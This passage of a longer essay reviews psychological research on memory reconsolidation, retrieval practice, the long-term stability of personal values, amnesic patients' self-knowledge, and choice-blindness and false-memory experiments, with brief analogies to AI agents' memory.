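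The two teams and the journal eventually agreed on a list of rules that roughly matched those judgments. Chalkia and colleagues recruited 246 people and analysed 124, 62 in each group. Fear came back in both groups. The reminder was expected to reduce this recovery, but the group with a reminder scored 0.21 on their measure of it and the group without one scored 0.16. The difference was small (0.17 of a standard deviation) and could easily have been chance.

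Some of the replication team reanalysed the original data and published the result under the original title, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2020). The benefit of the reminder appeared only with the exclusions that Schiller and colleagues had made by judgment. Under any consistent exclusion rule, fear returned about equally in the groups. McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the 2010 experiment should no longer count as evidence for the effect. This is a serious problem for the popular claim, since so many people first heard of it through this experiment.

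Studies disagree on whether the effect exists. Chalkia and colleagues cite a dozen successful follow-up studies, two of them from the original laboratory, and ten failures. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found a small to moderate benefit in people and no significant benefit for fear in animals, though smaller studies tended to report larger effects. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, published in 2026, reports that only a minority of later studies reproduced the result.

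When the procedure does work, it may not always work by reconsolidation. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) found that a reminder before extinction could also reduce fear in the short term, whereas fear in Nader's rats was still intact after four hours. The researchers used magnetic stimulation to interfere with part of the prefrontal cortex, which people use to control their thoughts and actions, and found that the short-term effect depended on that region working normally. They suggest that the short-term and long-term effects have different mechanisms, and they accept that the evidence for reconsolidation in the long-term case still needs support from neurobiology.

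### Objects in a blue basket

Hupbach and colleagues tested episodic memory, which is closer to autobiographical memory than a fear of coloured squares is, using lists of everyday objects. On a Monday, an experimenter took 20 objects out of a bag one at a time, including a balloon, a teabag and a toothbrush, and put them in a blue basket. Students practised until they could name at least 17 objects or had tried four times.

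On Wednesday, 12 of the students met the same experimenter, who showed them the empty basket and asked what they had done with it. She stopped them if they began to name objects. Another 12 met a different experimenter in a different room and had no reminder. Both groups then learned a second list of 20 objects. A third group of 12 had no session on Wednesday. On Friday, everyone tried to recall the first list.

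The groups remembered about the same number of objects from Monday. But students who had seen the basket on Wednesday also mistakenly recalled significantly more objects from the second list as being from Monday than the others, who rarely made this mistake. When Hupbach and colleagues repeated the experiment but tested people on Wednesday, right after the second list, hardly anyone made it. The error took time to appear, as reconsolidation would predict. It also went in only one direction, since the reminder didn't affect how well people remembered the second list.

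A more ordinary explanation is that the students may have remembered both lists well but lost track of which object belonged to which day. The basket could have made this more likely, because it put people back in Monday's frame of mind just before they learned Wednesday's objects. The reminder group also had the same experimenter on both days. *Episodic memory reconsolidation*, a follow-up by the same researchers, asked people directly where each object came from, and those who had had a reminder still got it wrong for objects from the second set. This suggests that the errors were not only due to people saying whatever came to mind when they tried to recall a list. But someone could believe that an apple came from Monday because they had mislabelled their memory of the apple, even if their memory of Monday was unchanged.

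A brain-imaging study described in *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* gives some support to the labelling explanation. Researchers showed people pictures of scenes between the objects of the first list, which gave that list a recognisable pattern of brain activity. Days later, if this pattern reappeared just before someone saw a new object, that person was more likely to say afterwards that the object had been on the first list. This suggests that people link new objects to an old occasion when they are thinking about that occasion. Similarly, *Linking New Information to a Reactivated Memory Requires Consolidation and Not Reconsolidation*, a 2005 rat study, concluded that the brain connects new information to an old memory in the same way it stores any new memory.

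The delay is harder to explain this way, though Hupbach and colleagues themselves mention one possibility. People who have just learned a second list may actively suppress its objects while they try to recall the first, and they may have stopped doing so by Friday.

The experiment most relevant to identity may be the one in Schwabe and Wolf (2009), *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*. They asked people to recall neutral and emotional experiences from their own lives and then memorise an unrelated story. A week later, they remembered the neutral experiences less well, but not the emotional ones. The shop owner might therefore lose some details of an ordinary delivery if she thought about it and then read the newspaper. She would be less likely to lose details of the snowy morning, which means much more to her. This is only one study, and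 it measured how much people remembered rather than whether they drew different lessons from their experiences.

### How one recall can pull the next

People's earlier answers influence their later ones, however the disputes about reconsolidation are resolved. Donna Bridge and Ken Paller showed this in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion* (2012). Twelve people learned where 180 objects belonged on a computer screen. The next day they saw some of the objects in the middle of the screen and moved each one to where they thought it went. On the third day they did this for all the objects.

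Hardly anyone put an object in exactly the right place, so the experimenters could compare the direction of the errors. On the third day, people tended to place an object nearer to where they had put it on the second day than to where it had originally been. Someone who had placed a cup two centimetres too far to the left was likely to place it too far to the left again. Yet on the third day people were more accurate with the objects they had recalled on the second day than with those they hadn't. Recalling the cup helped them remember roughly where it was, but also preserved their mistake.

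Two attempts to place the cup could land close together because both rely on the same faulty memory, so closeness alone doesn't prove that the first attempt influenced the second. Even if it did, the old memory may have survived unchanged. By the third day, people could remember both learning the cup's position and placing it themselves, and mixing the two memories could have distorted where they put it.

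An account can also be wrong without any change in storage, because people fill gaps with what they would normally expect. Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, give the example of someone who is asked what they had for breakfast last Wednesday and names what they usually eat. A single recall can be wrong in this way even if nothing about Wednesday has changed in memory. If the person then remembers their answer, though, the guess becomes part of what they have to go on next time. (A later section follows this through many rounds of retelling.)

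### Recall also makes memories last

Students who test themselves usually remember more than students who reread their notes. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down everything they could remember, without being told what they got wrong. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled slightly more, 81% against 75%. After a week, they recalled only 42%, while the students who had practised recalling it remembered 56%.

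Something similar may happen in rats. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, rats learned that a place they had feared was now safe, a lesson that usually fades within a month. Three brief reminders, a week apart, kept it from fading.

Both results are compatible with reconsolidation. As Hupbach and colleagues say, the theory predicts only that a reopened memory can change, and the change might strengthen it, weaken it or add something. Retrieval practice is evidence against the popular inference that a memory must drift further from the truth every time someone recalls it. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, people who never tried to recall the passage forgot more of it than people who did.

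The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study of how people remembered the attacks of 11 September 2001. William Hirst and colleagues began surveying people across the United States within about a week of the attacks, then asked the same questions again over the next ten years. They published the ten-year results in 2015 as *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack of September 11, 2001*. Some questions were about the attacks, such as how many planes there were. Others were about the person's own circumstances, such as where they were and who told them the news. The researchers couldn't check the answers to the second kind, so they compared people's later answers with their first ones.

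Most of the forgetting happened in the first year. After that, people's answers changed little, even over a decade, and people stayed confident throughout. If each recall substantially changed a memory, ten years of anniversaries and conversations should have kept changing the answers, but there is little sign of that in these results.

Many of the answers that had stopped changing were wrong, or at least different from those given in the first week. When people had a fact about the attacks wrong, they tended to correct it later, probably because television, newspapers and other people kept repeating the right one. But when their account of their own circumstances had changed, they tended to repeat the changed version. People who followed the news more or talked more about the attacks tended to give more accurate answers about the public facts after ten years, but their answers about where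 they had been were no more consistent.

As Köber and Habermas suggest, other people's memories probably do limit how much a person's own memory of an event can change, if those people saw the event and still talk about it. But the people who discuss 11 September with someone usually weren't in the room when that person heard the news, so they have no reason to object if the person later remembers hearing it in the office instead of the kitchen. They also have no reason to object to a misremembered motive, since nobody else witnessed it. If the shop owner forgets in the first year that she bought from the distributor only because her usual supplier had let her down, she may tell the story of her hard-headed decision in almost the same words ten years later. She could use her invoices to correct the dates and prices, but not her reason for buying.

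## How stable are people's values, and do they depend on memory?

The shop owner from the earlier examples may misremember why she once bought from a distributor. This matters for her values only if what she cares about depends on what she remembers. To study whether it does, some researchers have surveyed large groups of people about their values repeatedly over the years, and others have studied a few patients who can't recall any events from their own lives.

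### Measuring what people care about

Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible, and opposite ones tend to conflict. Benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) are opposite power and achievement. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. The shop owner's loyalty to her suppliers would count as benevolence, and a wish to be rich as power. If being rich became more important to her, the theory predicts that benevolence would become less important.

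Many researchers measure values with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item briefly describes someone, such as a person who wants to be loyal to friends, and people rate how similar that person is to themselves. Because some people rate nearly everything highly, researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores measure how important each value is to a person compared with their other values.

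The questionnaires are still self-reports, so they measure the priorities people claim to have, which are only indirect evidence of the priorities they act on. If the shop owner sees herself as loyal but always buys from the cheapest supplier, she will still score highly on benevolence.

Even when people answer honestly, "stable" can mean two things. Rank-order stability, which Kemper and colleagues measured for themes in life stories, means that people keep their places relative to each other. Average-level stability means that the group's average stays the same. Suppose four people rate the importance of security from 1 to 6, and again ten years later. The last two columns show two ways their answers might change.

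| Person | First rating | Later, if everyone rises | Later, if neighbours swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Rank-order correlation with first rating | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The correlation in the bottom row comes from Spearman's formula, in which $n$ is the number of people and $d$ is how many places each person moved:

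$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When neighbours swap ranks, everyone moves one place, so the sum of $d^2$ is 4 and $\rho$ is $1 - 24/60$, or 0.6. The average stays at 3.5 even though all four people changed their answers. When everyone's rating rises, security has become more important to all of them, but the correlation is still 1.0.

Ana can't learn from either number whether her own priorities have changed, because that depends on how she ranks security against her other values. Some studies therefore also correlate each person's ranking of the values at one time with their later ranking, which is the closest a questionnaire comes to measuring value stability in one person.

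### What happens over several years

*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands for twelve years and measured all of the ten values except tradition.

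| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 adults, aged 20 to 28 | First 4 years | 0.69 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Same people | Next 4 years | 0.77 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | Same people | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

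The values of Vecchione's young adults became more stable as they got older. Leijen and colleagues also found the least stability in their youngest generation (0.34 over twelve years) and the most among Baby Boomers (0.47). But their figures are lower overall than Vecchione's, even over shorter intervals and with many older participants. The difference may be due more to how precisely each study measured values than to who took part.

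In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) similarly found that people's value priorities were highly stable over three years in a national sample of 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75. The one exception was that the stability of women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) peaked at 50 and then declined.

Averages do change, particularly among the young. In the Dutch study, stimulation and power became less important to Millennials over the twelve years, while security and self-direction became more important. The oldest generation hardly changed. Vecchione's young adults also came to care more about conservation values, but unlike the Millennials, they came to care more about power too. So people may generally grow more cautious with age, but the results differ for some values.

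Broad categories can also hide changes that cancel out. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people in which older people valued respect more than younger people did, but placed less value on behaving properly. Both values belong to conformity, so a person's conformity score could stay steady while both changed. The survey compared different people at one time, so generational differences could explain its results.

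The within-person rankings are more informative about individuals. In the Dutch study, the median participant's ranking of the nine values in 2020 correlated at about 0.70 with their ranking in 2008. The correlation was below 0.47 for a quarter of participants, and at least one almost exactly reversed their ranking. Most people therefore kept roughly the same priorities for twelve years, but a sizeable minority gave quite different answers.

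A person's most important values may also be the most stable. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 2,875 Australian adults over two years and found that values people considered more important tended to be more stable. Personality traits, by contrast, were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak. If loyalty is the shop owner's top priority, it is probably less likely to shift than her mild liking for novelty.

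### Lasting change or a bad day?

In the Dutch study, the correlation was about 0.54 when the surveys were one year apart and 0.53 when they were three years apart. A large part of the difference between any two surveys is probably noise, as when someone ticks a different box because they are tired or have just watched the news. If people's values had really changed that much in one year, the correlation would have fallen further after three.

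Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to separate these temporary differences from lasting ones. They compared two models of how person $i$ answers the same question at time $t$. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}$$

Here $\nu_{it}$ stands for whatever has influenced the person since last time. Each adjustment becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so changes last until something else changes them. (An agent that writes each new summary from the previous one works in much the same way.) In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency $U_i$:

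$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}$$

The same influences can still affect today's answer, but they leave the tendency alone, and the person drifts back to it.

Three surveys are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose someone opposes a policy in 2006 and supports it in 2008. If she updated her view, the 2008 answer is the best guide to what she will say in 2010. If she only fluctuates around a settled view, the 2006 answer is just as useful. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserved:

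$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_{i1}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and $\phi$ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer rather than the first. $\phi$ is 0.5 when people have settled dispositions and moves towards 1 when they actively update.

They applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which questioned the same adults three times over four years. Most estimates of $\phi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the measures (about 40%) showed no evidence of updating.

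One of their examples shows how little lasting change there was, even for a question with an above-average $\phi$ of 0.62. The survey asked 2,259 people whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second surveys, 257 of them changed their answer. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again the third time, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

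Their reasoning also helps to interpret the Dutch figures. If every change in people's answers had been a lasting update, the correlation would have fallen further with each survey, reaching about 0.02 over the twelve years (the product of the six correlations between neighbouring surveys). The actual figure was 0.44, which is much closer to what we would expect if people had settled dispositions. For a rough estimate of the real change, suppose nobody's values changed in the first year and noise alone lowered the correlation to 0.53. Correcting the twelve-year figure for the same amount of noise gives 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83. That would still mean some real change, but over more than a decade.

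Kiley and Vaisey did find exceptions. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed evidence of updating, at a time when many political leaders were changing their public positions on gay marriage. On some topics, including general political views and whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under seemed to update. Changes in behaviour also tended to last longer than changes in private attitudes. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes her more likely to keep going. Similarly, if the shop owner signs a two-year contract with a distributor, the contract commits her to buying there whether or not she remembers why she signed it.

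This doesn't prove that adults' values are fixed. Most of the questions were about attitudes and habits, which are narrower than Schwartz's values. The method also can't distinguish measurement error from temporary change, so error pulls $\phi$ towards 0.5 and hides some real updating. Nor can it detect a shift that affects everyone equally. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan all came to care one point more about security, the constant $\alpha$ would absorb the change. In later work with a different statistical method and more than 500 questions, the two sociologists found stronger evidence for settled dispositions, but those surveys also followed people for only a few years.

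Longer studies leave more room for change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the case for settled dispositions rests on short panels, while long-running ones have found changes after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running panels to develop a model with both a lasting early influence and the possibility of later change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, likewise found in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before. (One of the panels consisted of highly educated peace activists, who may not be typical, but a representative sample supported the result.)

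Together, the panel studies suggest that adults' values usually change slowly, and that most apparent change over a year or two doesn't last. This makes it less likely that ordinary remembering constantly revises people's values. It doesn't show that remembering keeps values stable, because stable values could depend on habit, temperament, general knowledge about oneself or the people one lives with.

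### Knowing oneself without remembering one's life

Studying people who have lost episodic memory is one way to find out whether values depend on it. The best-known is K.C., a Canadian who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. Afterwards he couldn't recall any event he had lived through, before or after the accident, though he still knew many facts about the world and his own life.

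The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, twice asked K.C. to judge how well a list of traits described him. Tulving's *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Individual Is Represented Abstractly* (1993) reports that K.C.'s answers were consistent and largely agreed with his mother's description of him. K.C. had been outgoing before the accident and was much quieter after it, and his answers described his personality after the accident. So he seems to have learned something new about himself without remembering any of the events he learned it from.

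Stanley Klein, Keith Rozendal and Leda Cosmides reported a similar case in *A Social-Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (2002). Their patient, D.B., was an elderly man whose brain had gone without oxygen during a heart attack. He couldn't recall personal experiences or imagine future ones, but he rated his own traits consistently, and his ratings agreed reasonably well with his daughter's ratings of him. His ratings of his daughter's traits, however, didn't match her view of herself. This suggests that people can still know their own character after losing knowledge of a close relative's.

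Both cases fit Conway's model, in which the conceptual self doesn't depend on any dated event. Damage to episodic memory would remove the memory of the snowy morning but leave the belief "I am loyal to my suppliers" intact. But these patients were describing themselves, and a person can describe herself as loyal long after she has stopped acting loyally.

Another study of K.C. comes closer to measuring behavior. In *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel* (2012), Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues repeatedly asked him to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Most people accept less money to avoid a long wait, and the amount they give up indicates how strongly they prefer the present. K.C. couldn't imagine spending the money or explain why he sometimes chose to wait, but his choices were as consistent as those of healthy people, and he discounted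 future rewards at a rate within the normal range. He seems to have had orderly priorities without any episodic memories to support them, though the rewards were hypothetical and patience isn't one of Schwartz's ten values.

### Moral judgement in amnesia

Healthy people are less willing to approve of harming someone for the greater good if they vividly imagine doing the harm themselves. This could be because vivid imagination draws on episodic memory, in which case people with episodic amnesia shouldn't show the effect. In *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016) found that they did. They could judge the dilemmas, and were also less willing to approve of the harm when they imagined the scenes in a more personal way.

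Other researchers have had different results. In one experiment, patients with damage to both hippocampi, which people need for episodic memory, were unusually opposed to harmful actions of any kind and had stronger emotional reactions to moral dilemmas. Losing episodic memory may therefore alter moral judgement. But the hippocampus also helps people picture complex scenes, so the patients might judge a dilemma differently because they imagine it differently, even if their values have not changed.

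Damage to the hippocampus may also make preferences harder to act on. Patients with such damage took longer than healthy people to decide which of two familiar things they preferred, and their choices were more random. The experimenters suggested that the patients had difficulty gathering evidence from memory while deciding. This agrees with Pillemer's idea that remembered episodes guide people as they make choices. Memory might therefore make people's behavior more consistent without being the basis of their values.

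### Preferences that shift without a remembered cause

If values can last without episodic memory, perhaps they can also change without it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, using the well-known finding that when people choose between two things they like about equally, they often rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something good and reduce the discomfort by changing their minds about it, which seems to require remembering the choice.

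Lieberman and colleagues had amnesic patients and healthy people rank art prints, choose between some of them, and rank them all again. The patients had very poor memory for their choices, but their preferences shifted as much as those of the healthy participants. The preferences of healthy people who did a distracting task at the same time also shifted as much. The researchers concluded that behaviour can change attitudes fairly automatically, without conscious memory of the conflict between the two.

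If this is right, people could forget why their preferences changed. Suppose the shop owner chose the distributor in a hurry, came to like it slightly more because she had chosen it, and then forgot the choice. She would have a new preference but no memory of what caused it.

But Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this kind of experiment can produce an apparent shift when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose someone slightly prefers a landscape print to a portrait but happens to rank them equally at first. She will probably choose the landscape and then rank it higher the second time, because she preferred it all along. Kiley and Vaisey dealt with the same problem in surveys, where a temporary deviation from a settled preference can look like a change.

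A later paper, *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, contradicts the idea that memory is unnecessary. It reports that preferences changed only for items that people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. This is strong evidence if the memory of the choice came before the change in preference. But people who don't remember which item they chose may guess that it was the one they now like more. Some of the "correct" memories could then be lucky guesses, which would make memory seem more important than it was.

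The amnesic patients' preferences can't have depended on remembering the choice, whichever explanation is correct. Either the choice changed their preferences without their consciously remembering it, or the shift was an artefact and they expressed the same existing preference twice. The dispute leaves open whether acting against one's preferences can change them unnoticed. Even a real shift would show this only for pictures, and a liking for a landscape is much easier to change than a commitment to fairness.

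### When memory fails but character remains

Neurodegenerative diseases damage memory and character to different degrees, so they offer another way to separate the two. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked relatives of patients with one of three diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. According to *Your Brain, Your Disease, Your Self*, their *New York Times* article about the study, 248 family members took part. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. Frontotemporal dementia often changes behaviour first, and can make a considerate person callous or impulsive. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis served as a comparison because it makes people seriously ill but mainly affects movement, and patients often keep most of their mental abilities.

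Frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on whether relatives felt the patient was still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols also analysed the symptoms separately and found that moral change had the largest effect. Memory loss had no measurable effect once they accounted for the other symptoms.

This result shows how patients seemed to their families, but not how the patients saw themselves. Relatives may also have noticed a loss of kindness more readily than a slow loss of memory, and the illness may have affected their view of everything else about the patient. As evidence about what people count as identity, though, the result goes against the common assumption that a person is above all their memories, because families seem to care more about whether someone still has the same moral character.

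Memory and values can be damaged separately. Many people in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia remember a good deal of their past, but their conduct changes anyway. A man who remembers being a devoted husband may still stop caring how his wife feels. So even if memory helps to keep values steady, having the memories isn't enough, and something else has to make them matter to the person.

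### How far the patients' evidence goes

K.C. and D.B. judged whether trait words such as "friendly" described them, which is different from judging values, such as whether friendship matters more than success. Traits and values are related, but they had different patterns of stability in the Australian panel, so whatever preserves one may not preserve the other. A direct test would have required giving K.C. and D.B. a values questionnaire before their injuries and again years later, which nobody did.

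There are also very few such patients, and no two have the same injury. D.B. and K.C. both lost episodic memory, but K.C. had extensive brain damage that included regions outside the hippocampus. One clear case is enough to show that a person can know their own traits without recalling episodes, but we can't infer from it how much episodic memory contributes in people who have it.

More importantly, K.C. and D.B. became amnesic as adults, after decades of making friends, keeping promises and seeing what happened when they broke them. Episodic memory may have helped form their values even if they no longer needed it to keep them, much as a language model keeps the dispositions trained into its weights after its memory store is wiped. They also kept much of their semantic memory, which could have guided them in place of episodic memory.

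People who lost episodic memory in early childhood would provide a better test of how values form. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three of them in 1997. They had damage to the hippocampus from an early age and couldn't reliably remember the events of their day, but they attended mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and picked up a fairly normal amount of general knowledge. The researchers studied how they learned facts, not what they cared about. If people like them had the usual range of values and kept them as steadily as the adults in Vecchione's and Leijen's panels, it would be hard to argue that values depend on remembering particular events. If their values were unusually changeable, episodic memory would look much more important than the adult cases suggest.

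## Can an altered memory change what a person values?

Psychologists have studied what happens when someone has a false memory and trusts it, which the cases of K.C. and D.B. can't show. They changed what healthy people believed about their own past, such as an opinion they had given a few minutes earlier or an illness in childhood, and then checked whether their attitudes or behaviour changed to match the false belief.

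### Defending an answer one never gave

Many of these experiments rely on an effect called choice blindness. A person makes a choice or states an opinion. The experimenter secretly swaps it for a different one, presents the replacement as the person's own, and asks them to explain it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made.

In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when counting everyone who said in a later interview that something had seemed wrong. Some people explained their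 choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

Which of two strangers is prettier matters little to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

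Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set of statements underneath. Two of the statements that participants then read aloud were the reverse of the ones they had rated, but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had given a 9 to a statement that surveillance should be forbidden now saw a 9 beside a statement that governments should be allowed to carry it out.

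Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. The totals were 44% and 50% when reversals they later said had seemed wrong were included. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

The participants' explanations make it less likely that they accepted the reversed answers out of politeness or because they had misread a complicated sentence. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of the participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants whose reversed rating was extreme also tended to argue more strongly for it.

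Weak opinions explain part of the result, since people were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a rating near either end of the scale. But they missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen a 1 or a 9, and people who said they had strong moral convictions were no better at noticing.

The general principles in this study are probably the closest that choice-blindness research has come to values, because a preference for welfare over personal integrity would apply in many situations. But Hall and colleagues told all the participants about the trick right after the interview, so they couldn't test whether arguing for the opposite view had a lasting effect.

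### A week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run twice at Lund University, with 140 people and then 232. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements about health care, education and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed with free homework help for all pupils now appeared to disagree. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button. The researchers waited a week before telling them about the altered answers.

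Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They were more likely to correct an answer when they had held the original opinion confidently. In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more answers. Political involvement made no measurable difference.

Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week after that, both times mixed in with new ones. The table gives the share of these later ratings on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

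| Original answer | First experiment, same day | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, same day | Second experiment, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row may overstate the effect because it includes only the alterations that people accepted. Those tended to concern opinions they held less confidently, which might have been more likely to change anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet selected at random which to alter. By this measure, the alterations moved people's ratings by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second when they answered again the same day. After a week, about 5 and 7 points remained, so the effect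 outlasted the day but shrank by over half in the first experiment and about 40% in the second.

Strandberg and colleagues think that people often learn their own attitudes much as they learn other people's, from what they have said and done. Someone who believes she opposed free homework help will infer that she is against it. On the day of the experiment, she may also have some memory of her original answer. If she gave equal weight to the original and altered answers, her new rating should be about halfway between them, which is roughly where the average rating was for the alterations that people accepted.

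But her rating would also be about halfway if she had no new view on homework and was only trying to repeat her earlier answer. The later surveys used the same statements, so a participant could answer from memory. This is less likely after a week than after a few minutes, but a rating on a scale can't rule it out. In the terms used for the purchasing assistant, the alteration changed the story these people told about their opinions. The study didn't test whether it also changed their conduct.

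### Do reasons make the change last?

In each experiment, half the participants only had to read out and confirm the answers on the tablet, while the other half also had to explain why they held each view. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who gave reasons shifted about 10 points further on the same day than those who only confirmed it. After a week, those who gave reasons were still about 20 points from their original answer, compared with about 10 for the others. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that making up reasons for a view helps it last.

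Giving reasons for an altered answer could plausibly shift a person's attitude further, and both experiments found a larger shift among people who gave reasons. But that comparison covers only alterations that people accepted, and those who had to give reasons corrected more of them (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). Perhaps having to defend an answer helped people with firmer opinions notice that it was wrong, which would leave mostly easily swayed people among those who accepted it. They would then have shifted further even if giving reasons had no effect on anyone's attitude. When the researchers included the corrected answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which could have been chance in either experiment.

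Among people who accepted an alteration in the second experiment, the length of their explanation didn't predict the size of the shift either. Explanations lasted about a minute and a half on average. However, among people who eventually corrected an alteration, those who had taken longer over it did move slightly towards the false answer. The researchers' informal impression was that these people often began to argue for the false answer before they realised something was wrong.

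### How far the effect extends

Choice blindness can also alter what people remember of an event. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered questions about a short film and then saw their answers again, with some altered. When they missed an alteration, their memory of the film later changed to match it 68% of the time. Only 19% of the unaltered answers changed.

The evidence about preferences is more mixed. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people came to like a face more after mistaking it for their choice, but according to Strandberg and colleagues the effect had disappeared a week later. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) led people to make the opposite mistake. People rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it by the wrong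 movement, and this changed their later preferences.

Voting is a better test than faces, because it requires people to weigh many of their priorities at once. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign so that they appeared to belong to the opposite political camp. People detected at most 22% of the alterations, and some then changed how they said they would vote. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. It also found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made U.S. voters see themselves as more open to both candidates,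 at least for the moment.

### False memories and egg salad

Most of these studies asked people what they thought, but *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) recorded what people ate. The researchers asked 180 students in the Netherlands about their childhood experiences with food. A week later, they told 120 of them that a computer had analysed their answers and found that they had once been ill after eating egg salad. They told the other 60 nothing about egg salad. Everyone then received a plate of sandwiches with a choice of five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you. An experimenter noted which sandwiches each student took, without knowing which students had been told about the illness. Four months later, a different experimenter invited all the students to what seemed to be an unrelated taste test, and 153 came.

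After the researchers excluded a few people who might really have been ill, 41 of the remaining 117 who had heard the story came to believe it. Only three of the 41 said they remembered the illness, so most of them had acquired false semantic knowledge about themselves rather than a false memory of an episode.

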